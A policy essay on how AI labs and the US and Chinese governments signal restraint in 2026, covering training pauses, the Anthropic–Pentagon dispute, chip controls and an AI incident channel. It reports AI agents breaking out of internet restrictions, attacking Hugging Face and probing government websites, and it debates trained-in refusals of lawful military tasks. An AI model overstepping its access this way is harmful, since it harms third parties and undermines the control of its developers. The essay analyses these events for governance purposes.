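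The immediate cause of the September pause is less certain. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) tied the pause to an agent that contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press connected it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI stopped because it had trouble controlling its own systems. The Wall Street Journal reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters relayed it in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

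None of these steps was mainly meant to calm a competitor or a foreign government. That limits what a rival can learn from them, because even a reckless developer has good reasons to stop after its agents break into another company. Suppose 90 per cent of careful developers and 80 per cent of reckless ones would pause after such an incident. If a rival had thought the developer equally likely to be careful or reckless, the pause would raise its estimate that the developer was careful from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent.

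Incidents could still encourage restraint in another way, by giving every developer and government new evidence that these systems are hard to control. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states that fear a catastrophe more are more willing to pause, so a frightening accident might slow a race more than a gesture of goodwill would.

The Mythos decision was different because Anthropic made it before anyone had misused the model. Anthropic also gave up the sales a general release would have brought. But its aim was to keep the model from hackers, which didn't require keeping it from the US government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let outsiders use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. The court cited news reports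 that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, had begun to deploy the model. An official in Beijing could reasonably see this as restraint that kept the model from criminals but still gave American intelligence a new tool.

Outsiders could check whether a company was selling a model, but they largely had to trust what it said about training. METR investigated what the agents had done in the Hugging Face attack, but to confirm that OpenAI had stopped a training run, outsiders would have needed access to its computers throughout the pause.

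The two-week August pause also gave up little of the lead over China, which ChinaTalk estimated at six or seven months. American competitors were much closer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that Press Trust of India linked to OpenAI's second pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. So OpenAI's competitors did not stop when it did, although Anthropic had paused some of its own work that summer after its own incidents.

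More AI companies restricted access to their models than paused training. In September, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, and Google restricted early access to Argon. Restricting access is easier for other developers to copy than halting training, because a developer can still earn money from chosen customers and keep improving the model.

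### Proposals to slow down together

A company that fears losing ground might agree to slow down if its competitors did so too. Employees of AI companies called for joint restraint in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies.
2. The industry would coordinate the pace of progress.
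3. Countries would cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

On 29 September Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). The table shows the companies' public positions at the end of that month.

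| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Committed on its own | Pledged to match Anthropic | Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right" but was not reported to have made the same pledge |
| Coordination on the pace of progress | Proposed it | Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" | Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary |
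| White House accord | Signed | Signed | Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed |

The least demanding commitment had the most support. All six companies accepted an accord about how they supervise themselves, while two promised to let evaluators in, and neither of those two had promised to slow down by a stated amount. On the day of the accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, so a company had little reason to expect the government to make its competitors slow down.

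The evaluators might still solve the problem of checking a pause. Someone with continuous access to OpenAI's training records could tell its competitors whether a run had stopped, without revealing how the model worked. Companies could then promise to pause for as long as the others did. The evaluators would need access to all large runs, because otherwise a company could hide the one that broke the agreement. They would also need to be free to report what they found.

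An agreement among competitors to slow down might break American competition law unless the government approved it. Regulation would avoid that problem and also bind companies that would not slow down voluntarily. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. In its February policy, Anthropic had also favoured having outside bodies decide which developers must show that their systems were safe. It wanted countries to align their rules so that developers could not gain by following the weakest ones.

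### Would a slower leader only help a careless one?

Anthropic justified its February policy with the most common objection to unilateral restraint. If a careful leader slows down, a less careful developer may overtake it and build the dangerous system anyway. The careful company would then have less money for safety research and less influence over the rules.

The objection is sound when the leader is likely to lose its place. Suppose the leader's AI would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a careless competitor's would have a 15 per cent chance. A pause to improve safety would cut the leader's figure to 2 per cent. If the pause gave the competitor a 30 per cent chance of overtaking, the overall risk would rise to about 6 per cent. If the chance of being overtaken were only 10 per cent, the risk would fall to about 3 per cent. The pause would reduce the overall risk as long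 as the chance of being overtaken stayed below about 23 per cent.

A short pause by a company with a long lead should therefore usually be safe. Anthropic's policy reflects this by committing the company to delay a highly capable model if no competitor is close. But a company might not recognise that its lead is long enough, because it makes money by going ahead and so has a reason to see danger in every competitor.

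A company that refuses to pause because it thinks its rival is careless may also be wrong about which of them is careless. If two companies each put their own risk at 5 per cent and the other's at 15, both will refuse to pause for the same reason. At least one of them must be mistaken, but neither has to admit it. Outside evaluators could help by comparing the companies' precautions. In 2026 Anthropic was among the developers that kept releasing models while OpenAI paused, and few people would call Anthropic the careless competitor.

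The example also assumes that the competitor works at the same speed whatever the leader does. But followers learn from the leader's models, as ChinaTalk argued about Chinese developers, so a slower leader may slow them too. A leader can also sometimes get competitors to follow by going first, as Anthropic did with OpenAI when it made its commitment on evaluators. But admitting an evaluator is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of progress, and no leading developer has yet tested whether a long voluntary pause would bring the same response.

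### A supplier's limits and the Pentagon

A developer can also hold back by limiting what its customers do with its model. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War shows how a government customer may react to such limits.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026 their terms of use allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking with it. The terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it is undisputed that Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the defence department used Claude. A foreign rival could see even less of that use.

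In autumn 2025 the department asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of domestic surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. The policy would have done little to reassure a Chinese official, because it permitted hacking of foreign targets.

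Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, instructed his department in January 2026 to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract. On 24 February he met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The judge later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that it was essential.

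Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations.

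Besides the insults, the government had a serious argument. An army that plans around an AI system needs to know the system will work when lives depend on it. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later said the company had wanted officers to call it in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the court had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

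Part of the government's fear was mistaken. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department was running it, and the government did not rebut this. The department and its cloud providers also tested each new model before using it. But testing would not remove a refusal that Anthropic had already trained into the model, and a court later decided an appeal on this point.

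Anthropic's restraint put at risk an agreement worth up to $200 million, and the company presented evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By Quek's standards, a loss of that size is a strong signal that Anthropic meant what it said about the two limits.

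OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with the department. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, having just lost the business to OpenAI. Some OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in a brief to the appeals court.

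Officials still wanted Anthropic's product while they were punishing the company. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The military also kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

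### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington because the department had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against it on 27 August. She found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views and had given the company no fair chance to respond. The law in her case covers the risk of sabotage by an "adversary", and she decided that Anthropic was not one. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that the company won four of its five claims. But Lin accepted that the department may buy AI from any supplier it likes.

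On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was hostile. The majority noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse necessary ones. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

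The two courts worked from the same record but disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The Washington majority found that the designation it reviewed followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with the company's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but it may not bar them from all other business with Anthropic. The rest of the government may still use Claude.

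Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider the ruling, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The Trump administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects a rehearing because in three major cases since 2018 the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

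If the September ruling survives, it will also affect proposals to reassure foreign rivals. Patell and Guest suggested training models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. An American company could still build such a model, but the Department of War could exclude it because it might refuse a lawful military task, and then buy from a developer that had set no such limit. A rival would have reason to trust the refusal only if the government had chosen to be bound by it and had made it hard for a later secretary of war to buy a different model.

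## What Washington and Beijing have signalled since 2023

Neither the United States nor China has promised the other that it will use only AI that refuses to help with an attack. Since 2023 they have made statements about human control and planned a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Each has also withheld technology or materials the other needs to build AI. The table grades the main diplomatic steps.

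| Step | Cost to the two governments | What a rival can check | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Officials' time | Only that they took place | Cheap talk |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | A little for China, which departed from Russia's position | Only the text | Mostly cheap talk |
| National rules on autonomous weapons | Little, because each side wrote its own | The text, but not how armies apply it | Cheap talk |
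| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Little so far | Whether warnings arrive and prove true, once the channel works | Cheap talk that could become checkable |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | None that is visible | Nothing on military AI, because no text mentions it | Cheap talk |

### More than a year for one sentence

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser and had no reason to play down a success, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting was the first of its kind and brought no significant results. Sending a delegation is weak evidence of restraint, because a government that planned to race would also have sent one, if only to learn what worried the other side.

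In November 2024 Biden and Xi jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan explains that Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. Agreeing therefore had a small downside for Beijing, because it showed that China differed from Russia.

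But even an aggressive leader would want to decide personally when to use nuclear weapons, so the statement does little to distinguish restrained governments from aggressive ones. It also doesn't cover AI systems that might find targets or advise the leader. Neither side can inspect the other's nuclear command system.

The two countries' policies on autonomous weapons restrict their armies even less. A Pentagon directive from January 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable if they were lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, one that can be switched off would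 be acceptable.

Both armed forces want more autonomous systems. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said the Chinese military had sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A law would be a stronger signal of restraint than a directive, because a defence secretary could not rewrite it alone. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to protect human responsibility and judgement in the American armed forces, but Congress has not passed them.

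### The September agreement

Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that month that he didn't think China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead. He wanted to start from American practices and values and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Beijing could easily interpret that as a plan for the country leading in AI to write the rules.

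In September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and the two sides proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Trump and Xi took up the idea in Washington a few days later. The White House announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, due to meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

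Both governments confirmed the AI safety channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the channel may be less settled than that suggests, because in November The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore it.

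Bessent promoted the channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported his remarks on the dialogue but did not mention the channel (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). The omission is weak evidence of Beijing's reluctance, since the story was a short report on a gala dinner.

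### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump said they would create "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent was much more specific. He claimed on CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He called this one of the major achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

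The Chinese account is more general. According to the Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He said nothing specific about armies, and the account presents these steps as what Xi wanted, not as something Trump had agreed to. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

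Xi may have agreed privately, or Bessent may have described a general remark about human control as a military commitment. The leaders could put a promise in writing when they wanted to. On the same day, they and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

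Bessent's wording leaves it unclear how much human involvement the promise requires. In the same interview, he said both that humans must take part in any military decision and that no major operation should start "without a human being involved". If an admiral approved an operation and 200 drones then chose their own targets for six hours, that would break the first version but satisfy the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

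The understanding would cover far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons if it held. But it is a weaker signal, because the two governments have not endorsed the same wording the way they did in 2024.

### Chips, models and rare earths

In October 2022 Washington restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and tightened the rules a year later. It wanted to stop China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage", in the words of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

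American policy on chip exports has since both loosened and tightened. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In May it clarified that exporters also needed licences to supply Chinese-owned firms outside China (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

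The newest rule, announced on 16 November, requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling advanced chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on.

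Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so a limit of 330 also affects much smaller projects. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that Washington exempted some commercial systems, including those that recommend products or posts, and gave existing data centres 90 days to get licences. A Chinese official could still see the measure as aimed at the whole AI industry, not only the army.

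The US rule restricting remote access to advanced semiconductors took effect on the day Trump and Xi met (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule departed from the leaders' consensus (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

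The rule may have had more to do with American politics than with China. Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai, blamed domestic pressure and rivalry between departments, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. If he is right, the rule reveals little about Washington's long-term aims, but it gives Beijing another reason to doubt American promises, because domestic politics could change policy.

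Washington has restricted models too. The June directive that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models also covered citizens of allied countries, so it was poor evidence of hostility towards China in particular. The accusation that Chinese developers copy American models is aimed more directly at China. It gives Washington a reason to withhold more models, and it implies to the Chinese public that their companies succeed by theft.

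China's strongest countermeasure is its control over rare earths, metals that makers of chips and other AI hardware need. In autumn 2025 it imposed what Sullivan calls "extreme" export controls on them. That November the White House announced that China had agreed to effectively eliminate those controls (*Fact Sheet*, 2025). In return for the wider trade truce, Washington suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

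A year later, Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States were still about 75 per cent below their level before the controls, according to a figure from the think tank CSIS cited in CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China had learned not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once. Delivering in stages protects Beijing if Washington changes its mind, but it may look like cheating to Washington.

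China is also considering export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. Its ministries say they want to stop AI from escaping control or spreading improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). American officials defend their own controls in much the same way, and each side will probably doubt the other's explanation.

### Can a country deny chips and still be believed?

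Both a peaceful government that feared the Chinese army and an aggressive one that wanted to dominate might restrict chip exports. Suppose 70 per cent of peaceful governments and 90 per cent of aggressive ones would impose such controls. If Beijing had thought the two types equally likely, the controls should raise its estimate of the chance that Washington is aggressive from 50 to only about 56 per cent.

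Controls could have a larger effect on Beijing by making American dominance more likely. In the earlier example based on Patell and Guest's game, the rival attacks once it sees a more than 20 per cent chance that the leader will exploit it. Suppose Beijing sees a 40 per cent chance that the United States will become dominant and a 45 per cent chance that it would then exploit its position. The overall risk is 18 per cent, so Beijing waits.

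If an American promise lowered the second figure, the chance of exploitation, to 40 per cent, while new controls raised the first to 60 per cent, the overall risk would rise to 24 per cent, even though Beijing trusted Washington more than before. To bring the risk back to 20 per cent, the promise would have to lower the chance of exploitation to one in three. A country that widens its lead therefore needs a more convincing promise to keep its rival as secure as before.

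Bessent denies that the AI race conflicts with the agreement on military decisions. He called them "two very different" matters and said that America "must stay ahead". Separating them makes sense for a narrow safety rule, since two rivals can both want to avoid an accidental war, but it doesn't work for a promise not to exploit a lead, because such a promise matters more to the rival as the lead grows.

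### The case for controls

Supporters argue that chip controls make conflict less likely. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and help protect America's lead. If the Chinese army has less powerful AI, American leaders also have less to fear from it and less reason to attack first.

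Bessent adds that leading American companies provide the best defence against cyberattacks that use AI. He wrongly claims that any such attack comes from Chinese models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and suspected Russian spies used Anthropic's Claude against Ukraine.

A lead could also give Washington time for caution. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader is more willing to pause when it is far ahead. A larger lead might also help diplomacy. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in a discussion reported by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks. If controls convinced Beijing that it could not win, it might prefer an agreement.

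But Beijing might also turn to sabotage, or build its own chips. Trump acknowledged that if America didn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, as they tried to develop alternatives. He thinks these alternatives are probably many years behind. If they improve, American export records will cover fewer of China's chips, and Washington will find it harder to check compliance with any future limit on AI development.

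The argument that export controls buy extra time is sound only if Washington uses that time to be careful. So far, the US government has mainly tried to extend its lead. Controls would do more for stability if Washington offered to relax them in return for something it could check, such as Chinese reports on large data centres. Beijing would then gain by showing restraint, whereas unconditional controls stay in place whatever it does.

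### How an incident channel would work

Neither government has published a procedure for the incident channel, but the proposals that VOA collected from American experts suggest one:

1. A company or a victim discovers that an AI agent has entered a computer system it was not supposed to reach.
2. The company reports this to its own government.
3. Technical staff there check the facts and decide whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad.
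4. They alert their counterparts in the other country.
5. The other side checks its own networks and replies. If the incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, the message goes quickly to both leaders.

The two governments would first have to agree on what triggers a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested a warning when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

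These proposals could produce very different channels. Suppose American agents entered 100 Chinese systems in a year and did serious harm in two. Triolo's trigger would lead to 100 warnings, which would give both staffs practice but might make the urgent ones easier to miss. If only serious harm triggered a warning, there would be two, and officials might use the channel for the first time during an emergency.

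Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Governments could report companies' accidents and criminals' attacks, but they would be unlikely to announce their own attacks.

Triolo said that before the channel could work, both countries would also need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Even a strict reporting deadline would not help if a company did not know what its agents had done, as OpenAI did not when Hugging Face disclosed the July attack. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have called Washington before US officials had any information about it.

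Triolo thinks technical staff could answer the calls, working through existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. They would need permission to share basic facts without waiting for a senior official, since fear of blame may be why the Chinese military refused an American call after the 2023 balloon incident.

Secrecy may be the hardest problem. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods but will last only if both sides protect sensitive information. A warning detailed enough to help China find an intruder might also reveal a software flaw that American spies were using. The United States could give the time and source of the traffic without explaining how the agent got in, but China might need more than that to repair the damage.

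Some warnings would be credible because the sender would give up an advantage by making them. If Washington told Beijing about an intrusion that Chinese engineers had not found, the engineers could confirm it from their own records. A government that wanted to use the intrusion for spying would lose its access by reporting it, so the warning would be more convincing than an apology after China had discovered the intruder. Several accurate warnings of this kind could give Beijing some reason to believe the next one.

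The US and Chinese armed forces already have channels that could handle incidents with autonomous weapons. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers met in Shanghai later that month to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Extending those rules to drones would probably be easier than writing new ones.

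Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods could help both countries find dangerous models before release. But a good test of hacking ability also helps a developer train a model to hack better, so each side may share only its simpler tests. Sam Bresnick of CSET has a more modest aim. He wants each side to explain how it sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them.

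### Why neither government has agreed to slow down

A slowdown would require much more of both governments than a warning channel would. Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins", using "SI" for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate" safety rules, but that he would reject rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Because Trump expects so much from winning, he has little reason to accept a pause unless he also expects a disaster that would outweigh the gains.

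The gap between the countries makes a shared pause harder. Washington would worry that China was secretly catching up, and Beijing would worry about being kept in second place. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told the Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Xi has called for human control of AI, but that doesn't require him to slow its development. He would probably see slowing down while the chip controls stayed in place as a second concession, on top of accepting the controls.

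Each side would also struggle to verify that the other had paused because, as Sullivan points out, algorithms are much harder to count than missiles. In the United States, many competing private companies would have to comply. Some experts expect AI to spread over decades and others expect superintelligence within years, so the two governments may not agree on how urgent a slowdown is.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, according to CNN, and many of them want tighter technology controls. One House Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If Congress supported both tighter controls and a pause, it might slow American companies while giving Beijing another reason to distrust Washington.

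Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce expires on 10 January, and any extension will probably wait until that meeting. Analysts expect the summit to involve a lot of pageantry, like the earlier ones. Shen told Reuters that he does not foresee much progress beyond stability, "and that's enough". For AI, it would be useful if the presidents put in writing what Bessent says they agreed in Shenzhen and defined a "major" military action.
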